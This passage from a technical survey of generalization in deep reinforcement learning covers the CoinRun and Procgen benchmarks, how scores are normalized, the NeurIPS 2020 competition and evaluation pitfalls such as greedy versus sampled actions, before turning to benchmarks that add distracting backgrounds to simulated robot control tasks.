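| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 4,000 training levels, the smaller network still had a gap of 12 percentage points between training and test performance, while the deeper IMPALA-CNN had a gap of 2. Cobbe and his co-authors write that IMPALA-CNN did better on the test at every training-set size, but their figures show one exception: with 100 levels, both networks solved two thirds of the test levels. IMPALA-CNN did better only when it trained on more levels.

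A network with twice as many channels as IMPALA-CNN and five residual blocks instead of three did even better, although the researchers saw diminishing returns beyond that size. They also caution against comparing agents only by how fast they learn on unlimited levels, because well-chosen training settings can speed up learning there without helping an agent generalize from a limited set. They prefer to train on a fixed set of 500 levels.

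The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, a second game from the same study, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it and has to remember where it has been. Agents that trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes.

### Regularization and randomness

Regularization covers the methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. The researchers tried four of them on IMPALA-CNN agents with 500 CoinRun levels:

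- L2 regularization penalizes large weights in the network.
- Dropout switches off random units during training.
- Batch normalization rescales the outputs of each layer using the statistics of the current batch of data.
- Data augmentation, in this case, covered random rectangles of the image with random colours.

All four methods improved test scores, though dropout helped less than L2 regularization. Combining the three methods other than dropout gave only slightly better results than the best of them alone, so the researchers suspected that these methods address much the same cause.

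Adding randomness to the agent's actions improved test scores by more than any of the four regularization methods, according to the study. This was true both when the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one and when the researchers raised PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The comparison is imperfect because these agents trained for 512 million steps and the agents with L2 regularization trained for half as long. In the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent overfitting. Cobbe and his co-authors expected the benefit of randomness to vary greatly between environments.

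### Procgen: sixteen games

A method that does well on CoinRun may not do well on other games, so Cobbe and colleagues made CoinRun the first of 16 games in Procgen, which they released in December 2019. Some of the others resemble arcade classics. Leaper, for example, is based on *Frogger*, and Chaser on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Each game is a separate CMDP, and researchers normally train a separate agent for each. All the games use 64 × 64 pixel colour images and the same 15 actions, though some actions do nothing in some games.

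In every game, the generator chooses the background and the drawings for characters and objects. It also randomizes features specific to each game. Maze builds mazes from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. Leaper varies the number of road and river lanes and the timing of the cars and logs. BigFish, in which the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, varies when and where the other fish appear. The designers believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable, but they could not guarantee that all of them are. Procgen's version of CoinRun leaves out the squares that encode speed, which makes it considerably harder than the original, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

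Cobbe and colleagues recommend two protocols for measuring generalization.

| | Hard mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels per game | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps per game | 200 million | 25 million |
| Test levels | full distribution | full distribution |
| Approximate computing time per game with PPO | 24 GPU-hours | 3 GPU-hours |

Procgen's hard-mode test of generalization has no formal limit on training length, but the original experiments use 200 million steps. A separate protocol measures sample efficiency, or how quickly an agent learns, by training and testing it on the full distribution of levels. "Hard" and "easy" describe whole distributions, so a particular hard-mode level can be easier than an easy-mode one, as Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) show with an example in *C-Procgen*.

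Later papers apply these protocols with small changes that readers can miss. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 seeds in easy mode and tests only on later seeds, which keeps training levels out of the test. Excluding the training seeds hardly affects the score because there are so many possible seeds. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also trains on 200 levels per game, but half are easy and half are hard, and its main results are returns on those same levels, so they don't measure generalization.

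### Score normalization

Raw returns differ in scale from game to game. To average them, Cobbe and colleagues convert the raw return R into

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are constants for each game and mode. R_min is the return of a policy that trained with its observations blanked out. In hard-mode CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so an agent that saw nothing still reached the coin in about half the levels. An agent that solves 80% of levels has a raw return of 8 and a normalized return of 0.6.

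R_min is the return of a blind policy, which can still learn which actions usually lead to reward, so it is not the same as the return of a uniformly random policy. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) recommends using the random policy's return as the reference point.

For 11 of the games, the designers worked out R_max from the rules. For three others, they generated many levels and averaged the best achievable reward. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious practical maximum, so the designers used the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps, 40 times the usual training. A normalized score of 1 in these two games therefore means matching that PPO agent.

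The normalized return also depends on the difficulty mode. A raw return of 20 in StarPilot becomes 0.55 with the hard-mode constants and 0.28 with the easy-mode ones. The benchmark score is the mean normalized return over the 16 games.

### From 100 to 100,000 levels

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment on all 16 games, training each agent for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they could generalize to new ones at all. The designers chose 500 levels as the standard because generalization begins near that point. Most agents still overfit heavily with 500 levels, which leaves room for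 better methods to improve on them. In some games the gap at 500 levels is small only because the agent does poorly on both training and test levels.

In many games, the training return also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. In supervised learning, training accuracy usually falls as the dataset grows, because a hundred thousand photographs are harder to fit than a hundred. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun with several coins to find, the training score fell and then rose as levels were added. Agents averaged 14.0 points on their training levels with a set of 100, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with an unlimited supply.

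Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A classifier is given the correct label for every training photograph, however difficult, but a reinforcement learning agent gets a reward only when it achieves something, so it learns very little from a level where it makes no progress. Suppose a CoinRun level has four obstacles and an untrained agent clears each with probability 1/20. It will reach the coin about once in 160,000 attempts. If the agent has already learned on easier levels to clear nine obstacles out of ten, it will reach the coin in about two attempts out of three. A random mixture of levels includes easy ones, which can prepare the agent for the rest without anyone arranging them in order.

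A random set of 100 levels has roughly the same proportion of easy levels as a set of 10,000, so the explanation depends on what the agent learns from them. When there are only a few levels, the agent can memorize a route through each easy one, but these routes are useless on other levels. With many levels, however, it does better to learn how to clear obstacles in general, which also helps on the hard training levels. Cobbe and colleagues include this condition in their explanation, saying that training return improves if the agent learns to generalize across its training levels.

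Another experiment by Procgen's designers fits this account. In each of eight Procgen games, they hand-picked one level where an agent acting at random would almost never find a reward. PPO trained on that level alone for 200 million steps and finished with an average return of zero in all eight games. Easier levels evidently matter, but this experiment changed both the number of levels and their difficulty. A direct test would compare equally large training sets with and without the easy levels, and neither the Procgen study nor the CoinRun study included one.

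### Network size across the sixteen games

Larger networks also did better beyond CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN by 1, 2 and 4. The largest network had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest, because parameters grow roughly with the square of the number of channels. Larger networks learned faster on the full distribution and scored higher on new levels after training on 500 levels, though some games benefited more than others. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn, although it had solved 90% of the original CoinRun levels when given unlimited training levels.

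The larger networks also learned faster when every level was new, so part of their higher test score may come from better learning in general rather than from resistance to overfitting. The same may be true of the gains from later architectures.

The variety of levels also made training less stable. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, learned almost nothing useful with its default settings. The researchers suspected that the differences between levels made the network's updates very noisy, and averaging the updates over eight parallel workers greatly improved the results. PPO still performed more consistently across the 16 games.

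### The shift between training and test levels

Procgen draws its training and test levels separately from the same distribution. The levels differ in layout and appearance, which Kirk and colleagues classify as state and observation variation. Each game's rules and goal stay the same. For example, saws kill the character in every CoinRun level, and the goal in Maze is always to reach the cheese.

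Two games depart slightly from this description. In BossFight, the generator also sets the boss's health and its sequence of attacks. In Plunder, it determines which pirate ships are enemies and which are friendly, so hitting the same kind of ship can earn a reward in one level and a penalty in the next. Plunder shows the colour of the enemy ships in a corner of the screen, so a single policy can still be optimal in every level. Both games also vary these features during training, so the test levels don't introduce a new kind of change.

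Testing on new levels from the same generator can't detect a behavior that works only because of something all those levels share. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right scores as well as one that has learned to go to the coin. Researchers later showed the difference by moving the coin.

### The objection to seeds

Kirk and colleagues' objection to purely seed-based benchmarks applies to Procgen. A new seed in Leaper changes the lanes, traffic and graphics together, so researchers can't tell from a lower score on new levels which change hurt the agent. To measure the effect of one factor, they have to label the generated levels or separate the generator into its parts. It is also hard to verify that a test level contains a new combination of familiar parts, so Procgen is a poor test of whether agents can recombine what they have learned.

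In *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) repeat this objection against Procgen and three similar benchmarks. They ran their experiments on CARL, a suite in which researchers directly set features such as gravity and mass.

Procgen offers slightly more control than the objection suggests. The documentation for EnvPool, a software library that includes the games, lists switches that remove the backgrounds, restrict the visual themes or simplify the graphics to plain colours. No switch sets the number of lanes in Leaper, but a researcher could train an agent with the backgrounds on and test it on the same levels with them off, which would separate part of the appearance from the layout.

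C-Procgen, Tan and colleagues' version of Procgen, lets researchers set more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, including map size, character speed and rewards. It runs about 10% slower than the original. A researcher could use it to train an agent on Leaper levels with few lanes and test it on levels with many. But C-Procgen has no standard division into training and test settings, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that results obtained with different settings will be difficult to compare.

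A good argument for random levels is that a generator produces combinations of factors that nobody thought to include, whereas a designer who sets each factor by hand tests only the factors they thought of. Cobbe and colleagues wanted agents to handle every kind of variation in a game at once, and an agent that handles only one will score badly. *DiscoGen* (2026) also credits procedural generation with producing agents that generalize over a distribution of levels rather than just fitting the ones they saw. Kirk and colleagues accept much of this. They describe such benchmarks as testing a "general" form of generalization, mixed with a test of how well the algorithm learns, and they consider some random generation necessary to get enough variety.

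Procgen is useful for ranking learning algorithms but much less so for explaining the ranking. A new method that raises the average score over the 16 games has probably improved something broadly useful, but the score alone can't show whether the agent now ignores backgrounds, handles new layouts better, or simply learns faster.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

A public competition used Procgen to rank algorithms in this way. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people from 44 countries registered. Participants submitted code, and the organizers ran it to train the agents, so nobody could submit an agent that had trained for longer than allowed. The rules limited training on each game to two hours on one GPU and 8 million steps, less than a third of the steps in the easy-mode protocol.

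The organizers also built four new games, which the participants never saw. The submitted code trained a fresh agent on each of these games before the test, so the test showed whether an algorithm worked on a game it had not been tuned for, not whether a trained agent could play an unfamiliar game.

A warm-up round used only CoinRun, and the first scored round used three public games and one hidden one. In the second round, 50 teams competed on six public games and all four hidden ones, and the organizers introduced the limit of 200 training levels. Ten teams reached the final, which covered all 20 games and had two tracks. The generalization track limited training to 200 levels per game, while the sample-efficiency track allowed unlimited levels. In both tracks, the organizers tested each agent on 1,000 random levels and counted the best of three trials. These are the mean normalized returns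 of five finalists and the organizers' baseline.

| Team | Base algorithm | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI (1st in generalization) | PPG | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL (2nd) | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Gamma (5th) | PPG | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| Joao Schapke (8th) | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| three_thirds (10th) | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

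TRI won both tracks with Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), an extension of PPO that reuses more of its data by partly separating two stages of learning. The report's text lists PPG for the top two teams in generalization, but its results table and the description of MSRL's method both list PPO for second place. The two rankings differ considerably below first place, so learning quickly and generalizing from few levels are at least partly different abilities. Joao Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL came seventh with unlimited levels and second with 200.

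Both columns are test scores, so the difference between them measures how much an algorithm loses when its training levels are limited to 200, not its generalization gap. TRI lost 0.16 and the baseline 0.17, although TRI's score with 200 levels was three times the baseline's. Most of TRI's advantage was therefore already present with unlimited levels. With only 8 million steps, many agents were probably undertrained as well as overfitted, and the generalization track could not separate the two problems.

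MSRL's result suggests that ordinary tuning can achieve a lot. The team kept PPO unchanged but adjusted the network's size, the L2 regularization and the training settings, which closed about four fifths of the gap between the baseline and the winner in the generalization track. Data augmentation, batch normalization and dropout had all helped in the CoinRun study but did not help MSRL. Randomly shifting the training images did help TRI. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that no kind of augmentation worked for every method, and that its benefit sometimes became insignificant after a team had tuned everything else.

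Gamma improved its scores in every game by changing only how its trained agents chose actions during testing. A policy network gives a probability for each action. Always taking the most probable action could leave an agent stuck repeating a move that left it where it was, but drawing actions at random according to the probabilities made agents die too early on new levels. The team therefore drew actions at random but gave the more probable ones extra weight.

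## What a reported Procgen generalization gap measures

Gamma's result in the competition suggests that one trained network can score differently depending on how it picks its actions. If so, the generalization gap (training return minus test return) may also depend on this choice, which many papers don't mention. Abhisek Keshari, an independent researcher, studied this in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, a single-author preprint from September 2026.

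Keshari trained PPO agents on eight of the 16 Procgen games in easy mode, using 200 training levels, and tested them on 100 other levels. Each game had six training runs, three with the usual IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that also combines image features at several resolutions. The agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the easy-mode standard, and reached a mean normalized test return of 0.19. The results therefore describe weak agents, like those a researcher with little computing time might produce.

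Keshari evaluated the final network from each run for 384 episodes on each set of levels. The random floor is the average return of a policy that chose uniformly at random among the 15 actions and played the same random draws of levels under the same procedure.

### Sampled and greedy actions

During training, a PPO agent samples each action from its network's probabilities, so an evaluation that also samples measures the policy that PPO trained. A greedy evaluation always takes the most probable action, so it measures a different, deterministic policy from the same network. The two policies hardly differ if one action has a probability of 0.98 in almost every state. But where the most probable action has a probability of 0.12 and the next 0.11, the greedy policy always takes an action that the trained policy takes only 12% of the time.

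These are the average returns on held-out levels.

| Game | Random | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds and then leaves through an exit, avoiding falling boulders. With sampled actions, the agents scored five times as much as a random policy. With greedy actions, the same networks scored about half as much as the random policy, and all six runs scored below it. Reporting only the greedy score would make these agents look worse than chance, even though they had learned a good deal about the game.

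The gap changes too. In Miner, the sampled policy's return was 7.48 on the training levels and 5.93 on new levels, a gap of 1.55. The greedy policy's returns were 1.21 and 0.60, a gap of 0.61. Judged by the gap alone, the greedy policy looks better, although it collects about a tenth of the sampled policy's reward on new levels.

No correction factor converts between scores from greedy actions and scores from sampled ones. Greedy actions did better in all six FruitBot runs and in five of the six BossFight runs.

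Ghosh and colleagues give a simple example of how a deterministic policy can do worse than random guessing. An agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. It loses a point for each wrong answer, and the episode continues until it is right. Their DQN agent learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. That is the best policy on the training pictures, where it knows the answers, but on a new picture it may repeat the same mistake until the episode ends. With ten possible labels, random guessing would take ten tries on average. A version of the agent that switched to random guesses after one mistake did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

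Gamma noted that greedy agents in Procgen can get stuck in a similar way. Keshari considers this repetition a plausible cause of the greedy agents' low scores but did not isolate its effect.

### Actions with the same effect

Another possible cause is that Procgen's 15 actions include duplicates. In Miner, three actions move the robot left and three move it right. Suppose the network gives each leftward action a probability of 0.15 and its most probable action, which moves the robot up, 0.20. An agent that samples its actions goes left 45% of the time, while a greedy agent goes up.

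To test this explanation, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable group. In Miner, this changed the chosen group on 38% of steps, but the return stayed low, at 0.47. In CoinRun, it made the greedy score significantly worse. Duplicate actions therefore don't seem to explain the low scores. The test is rough, though, because Keshari identified the groups from states reached by random play. Adding up the probabilities also lowered the StarPilot score from 17.9 to 14.7, which suggests that some grouped actions do differ in the states a trained agent reaches.

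Duplicates do distort policy entropy, which researchers often log to see whether an agent has settled on a way of playing. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), summed over the actions a.

The policy's entropy is zero when one action has probability 1 and reaches its maximum of ln 15, or about 2.71, when all 15 are equally likely. In Miner, an agent that chooses evenly among the three leftward actions has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, which is 41% of the maximum even though the agent is certain to move left.

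Keshari measured this effect by copying a game state, trying every action from it and comparing the images and rewards over the next five steps. The number of distinguishable actions ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot. Between 32% and 66% of the agents' entropy came from choices among equivalent actions. In FruitBot, merging equivalent actions lowered the entropy from 2.08 to 0.70.

With a cut-off of 2.0, six of the eight games count as unsettled by raw entropy. Four of those six, including Miner and FruitBot, have sampled returns clearly above the random floor on new levels. Keshari chose the cut-off, and PPO's entropy bonus raises entropy by design, so a high value is a poor reason to discard an agent. It is a better reason to check the evaluation rule, since the six include both games with greedy scores significantly below chance.

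### Heist: a larger gap with the same test return

In Heist, the player searches a maze for coloured keys, opens the matching locks and steals a gem. The player scores either 10 points or zero on each level. Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, with 12 runs.

| Policy | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
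| Sampled, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Greedy, 8 million steps | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Greedy, 25 million steps | 3.55 | 0.92 | 2.62 |
| Random | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The sampled gap more than doubled with longer training because the agents got better at the 200 levels they practised. Their test return barely changed, and both times it was indistinguishable from that of random play, which also solved about 30% of new levels. The larger gap therefore doesn't show a loss of generalization, since the agents had no measurable ability on new levels to lose.

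The longer runs also collected experience from 256 copies of the game at once instead of 16, so they made only 381 updates to the network, compared with 1,953 in the shorter runs. The result shows that training return can rise without any gain on new levels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training time.

Even the random policy, which learned nothing, has a gap of 0.39. Each of its two returns has a standard error of 0.24, so the gap may be chance, or the training levels may be slightly easier. Running the random policy on both the training and test levels shows how much of a small gap could come from the levels.

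Beating random play is a lenient standard. The blind policy that Cobbe and colleagues use to set the zero point of their normalized scores got 1.5 in easy-mode Dodgeball. Keshari's sampled agents got 1.09, which is lower but still clearly above random play. Keshari accepts that beating random play does not prove competence and that a blind policy would be a stricter test.

Percentage gains in normalized return also depend on which score is set to zero. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* reports one such gain, a 40.8% increase from its method in aggregate normalized return on 600 unseen levels per game. If a method raises the return in CoinRun from 6.0 to 6.4, the improvement is 40% when zero is set at the blind policy's 5, but 15% when it is set at Keshari's random floor of 3.28.

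### The audit of twelve codebases

Keshari also read the evaluation code released with 12 Procgen projects between 2019 and 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, while the other, PPG, trains on the full distribution of levels. All 11 sample actions from their policy-gradient agents, which learn action probabilities directly, as PPO does.

Of the 11, only UCB-DrAC and Impoola deliberately set how the agent picks actions during evaluation. The evaluation code for the other nine doesn't set this explicitly. Three use sampling because it is the default setting, and six reuse the routine that picks actions during training.

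Six of the 11, including the code released with Procgen, measure the test score during training, as a running average over recent episodes. The network changes over that period, so the average combines results from different policies. All six compute the training score the same way, so the two scores are at least comparable. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead reports one evaluation at the end of training, on 100 parallel environments from each set of levels. If each environment contributes one episode, the standard error is about 0.46 for the mean return of an agent that solves 30% of Heist levels, and about 0.65 for the gap from a single run.

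The audit does not show that any published number is wrong, nor does Keshari claim that it does. Researchers may have used evaluation scripts they never released, and Keshari did not measure how much the running averages differ from the final network's test scores. None of the 11 codebases evaluated a policy-gradient agent greedily, so none made the mistake that Miner illustrates. The missing random floor is a more serious criticism of past work, because a sampled score can also be at chance level, as in Heist.

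### Few runs and the choice of average

Comparing two algorithms is harder than measuring one agent, because training the same algorithm again with a different seed produces a different agent. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, reanalysed six algorithms on all 16 Procgen games in easy mode, with 10 runs per game. For each game, they calculated how often a run of one algorithm beats a run of another, using all 100 pairs of runs and counting a tie as half a win. They then averaged the results over the games.

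UCB-DrAC, which picks image augmentations automatically, had only a 40–50% probability of beating PLR, which chooses the training levels to replay, despite a published claim of improvement. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities of 50–70%. These probabilities compare single runs, so a method with a small but real advantage could win 60% of the time. They also ignore how large each win is. A comparison based on one or two runs could therefore easily have come out the other way.

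Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every aggregate score. They compute it by drawing runs at random from each game's results, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as in the original set, and then recalculating the aggregate. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. They found that these intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only three runs per game.

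In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of safe robot control, the half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, after which more seeds helped little. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to agree. Keshari's study was also limited by its use of three seeds per network. In BigFish, the sampled agents averaged 1.22 with one network and 4.42 with the other, and the study could not establish that the pooled agents beat random play.

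Rankings also depend on how a paper combines scores across games. Many Procgen papers divided each return by PPO's return on the same game and averaged the results. Suppose a new method matches PPO in 15 games and scores four times as much in the 16th, where PPO barely scores. Its mean is 1.19, but the apparent 19% improvement comes entirely from one game. The median is 1, but it would still be 1 if the method scored zero in nearly half the games.

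Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. In the example it is 1. They also recommend normalizing with the fixed minimum and maximum scores of Cobbe and colleagues, who had chosen the plain mean because they designed the games to be similar in difficulty. Much of the trouble came from dividing by PPO's score. With the fixed constants, scores stay below 1, so one game can't dominate the mean in this way.

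However, the interquartile mean can hide failures. In *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration in mazes and other tasks, one version of the method ranked second by interquartile mean and fifth by median. It had failed completely on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean excluded those runs. A user who can train only one agent would want to know about those failures.

### What to report beside a gap

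A reader can interpret a Procgen gap only with some further information beside it:

- the training and test returns for each game, with the random policy's return on both sets of levels;
- whether the agent sampled its actions or took the most probable one, with the same rule on both sets;
- whether the scores come from one saved network or from an average taken during training;
- the number of episodes and the seed that selected the levels;
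- the number of training runs, an interval, and the method of averaging over games.

The seed for the levels affected one of Keshari's comparisons. The p-value for the difference between the two networks' test returns in Heist ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws of levels, so whether the difference looked significant could depend on the draw.

Most of these items take almost no time or compute. A random policy needs no training, and Keshari took only minutes to measure its returns. Extra training runs take much longer. At about three GPU-hours per game in easy mode, ten runs on all 16 games take 480 GPU-hours for each algorithm. Using few seeds is therefore understandable if the paper gives the interval, but there is little excuse for leaving out the action rule or the random floor.

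## Distracting backgrounds in simulated robot control

In simulated robot control, a researcher can change the camera image while keeping the physics and reward fixed, so the context in the contextual MDP affects only the observations. This allows a cleaner test of appearance than Procgen, where a new seed changes a level's layout and graphics together.

Most of these tests build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of tasks in which an agent moves simple jointed bodies in a physics simulator. In walker walk, a two-legged figure has to walk forward. In cartpole swingup, the agent pushes a cart back and forth until the pole hinged to it stands upright. The return for an episode lies between 0 and 1,000. An agent can receive exact joint positions and velocities, but the visual tests give it only images.

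Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that the view, lighting and background are constant in the original images, so every change in the image comes from a change in something relevant to the task. An agent therefore never has to tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

### Driving videos and a test with pure noise

*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) was an early attempt to add irrelevant changes. It replaced the black background of Atari games with videos of driving cars, and did the same to the floor in four simulated robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, another library of environments. The video frames ran in order, so the background moved smoothly.

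In four Atari games studied closely, agents scored best on the original black background, worse with random noise behind the game, and worst with video. In Amidar, noise hardly affected two of the algorithms, while video lowered their scores drastically. In Beam Rider, either noise or video stopped every algorithm from finding a good policy.

Background videos lowered scores on the robot tasks only a little. Zhang, Wu and Pineau suspected that the agents were ignoring the image rather than being robust to the distraction, so they replaced the whole image, including the robot, with random noise. Two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, still learned policies as good as before. The agents had become open-loop controllers, like the Brute on Atari. The researchers therefore left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended pure noise as a check on other tasks.

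They also wanted their benchmarks to separate training data from test data, but the video backgrounds come from the same 840 clips in both training and testing. An agent therefore has to learn despite the videos, but it doesn't have to cope with new ones.

### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone and colleagues applied the idea to the DeepMind Control Suite and added two more distractions, changes to the camera and to the colours. A difficulty parameter β between 0 and 1 controls these two, and the number of video clips controls the background.

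- The camera can swing sideways, rise and roll by up to 90° × β. Its distance from the robot ranges from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original.
- Each colour channel of each object can move by up to β from its original value.
- The background comes from up to 60 clips in DAVIS 2017, a video dataset. In most tasks the floor becomes partly or wholly transparent so that the clip shows through.

In the static setting, the distractions stay the same for a whole episode. In the dynamic setting, the camera and colours drift, and the clip plays forwards and backwards. The choice of clip is part of the context, but the current frame is part of the underlying state because it changes within the episode.

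The easy benchmark combines all three distractions, with four clips and β = 0.1, which limits the camera's turn to 9°. The medium benchmark uses eight clips and β = 0.2. The table gives average returns over six tasks after 500,000 steps. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good each action is. QT-Opt has no policy network and searches for the action with the highest estimate. RAD means the agent trained on randomly cropped images.

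| Method | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

With cropping, SAC and QT-Opt score about the same on clean images. In the easy static setting, QT-Opt scores 74% more than SAC, so a ranking from the clean suite does not carry over. Stone and colleagues also trained blind agents, whose camera faced away from the robot. The other agents barely beat them in the medium dynamic setting, so it is hard to rank methods there.

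The distractions also make one another worse. In the easy dynamic setting, QT-Opt with cropping keeps 80% of its clean score when only the camera varies, 97% when only the colours do and 87% when only the background does. With all three varying, it keeps 42%, compared with the 68% it would keep if the separate effects multiplied.

The agents trained under the same distractions they were tested on, so their low returns mean they had failed to learn the task well within 500,000 steps, rather than that they had failed to generalize. The table does not show how they would do with ten times as many steps.

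Researchers still use the suite. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) reports evaluating on held-out videos. It lists averages of 270 for SAC and 343 for QT-Opt, both with cropping, which match the 2021 easy dynamic results task by task. But Stone and colleagues mention held-out videos only for a separate experiment. If their benchmark scores come from videos seen in training, the older methods were given an easier test than the new one.

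### Training with distractions or meeting them later

"Robustness to distraction" refers to two different problems. In the first, distractions are present throughout training. The same pose appears in front of many backgrounds and earns the same reward each time, so the training data contain evidence that the background doesn't matter. In the second, the agent trains on clean images and sees distractions only at test time. This is the protocol with a single training context, so the agent's ability to ignore a new background has to come from the network's design or from something the researcher added to training.

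Stone and colleagues found that, after training without distractions, the best methods lost half their score at a colour difficulty of 0.6 or a camera difficulty of 0.2. Blending a video into the background at less than 10% strength had the same effect. Training with distractions helped a great deal with backgrounds, somewhat with the camera and hardly at all with colours.

They also tested agents on 30 held-out clips after training on different numbers of clips. As the training set grew, scores on the training clips fell, while scores on new clips rose and then levelled off. Training on moving clips worked better than training on still frames. The researchers suggest this is because a moving clip shows the agent a different background at every step.

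The DMControl Generalization Benchmark poses only the second problem. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, Hansen and Wang (2020) train agents for 500,000 steps in one clean environment per task, then evaluate them without further training on four test sets. The color_easy and color_hard sets change the colours of the background, floor and robot. The video_easy set replaces the sky with a video, and video_hard replaces everything behind the robot, including the floor, with a video.

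An agent trained with RAD had an average return over five tasks of 744 on color_easy, 568 on color_hard and 521 on video_easy. The drop from video_easy to video_hard is much steeper. The table gives the agent's returns on three of the tasks.

| Task | video_easy | video_hard |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 606 | 56 |
| Walker stand | 745 | 231 |
| Cartpole swingup | 373 | 110 |

Hansen and Wang found that their baseline agents tended to rely on cues such as shadows, which can correlate with reward in training but be absent during testing. Sonic agents similarly relied on the timer and the clouds.

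The two problems are easy to confuse because they use the same clips. *StarWM* (2026) trains its agents with the 100 video_hard clips playing behind the robot, and allows three million steps instead of the one million it allows on clean images. A score from that experiment and one from the original benchmark may both be labelled "video hard", although only the first comes from an agent that trained with the clips. *StarWM* also includes a setting that keeps the visual clutter but removes the smooth motion. Methods that learn whatever stays consistent from one frame to the next can learn features of the background video when it plays smoothly.

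### Why a moved camera is a different shift

Song and colleagues model observational overfitting by splitting the image into f, which has the same meaning in every context, and g, which is specific to one context. A new background changes only g. An agent that could cut the robot out perfectly and place it on the training background would be back in its training environment.

Moving the camera also changes f. The robot appears tilted, smaller or foreshortened, so separating it from the background is no longer enough. Suppose the camera rolls by 9°, the most that the easy benchmark allows. An upright pole then seems to lean by 9°, and a pole that leans by 9° the other way seems upright. The agent has to push the cart when the pole is really leaning and leave it almost still when the pole is really upright. It can tell which is the case by comparing the pole with the track under the cart, but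 an agent that had learned to ignore everything except the pole would misjudge the angle.

A large enough camera movement can also hide information. If the camera is turned by 90°, the agent looks along the track and sees the cart's motion mainly as a change in size. A policy that was optimal from the front may then have no equivalent from the side, so the principle of unchanged optimality may not hold. Backgrounds don't cause this problem as long as the robot stays visible.

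Colour falls somewhere in between, since it changes the robot's pixels but not its shape or position. In experiments by Stone and colleagues, agents tolerated a higher colour difficulty than camera difficulty. This is only weak evidence, though, because the two difficulties have no common unit. A β of 0.2 means 18° for the camera and a fifth of the colour range for an object.

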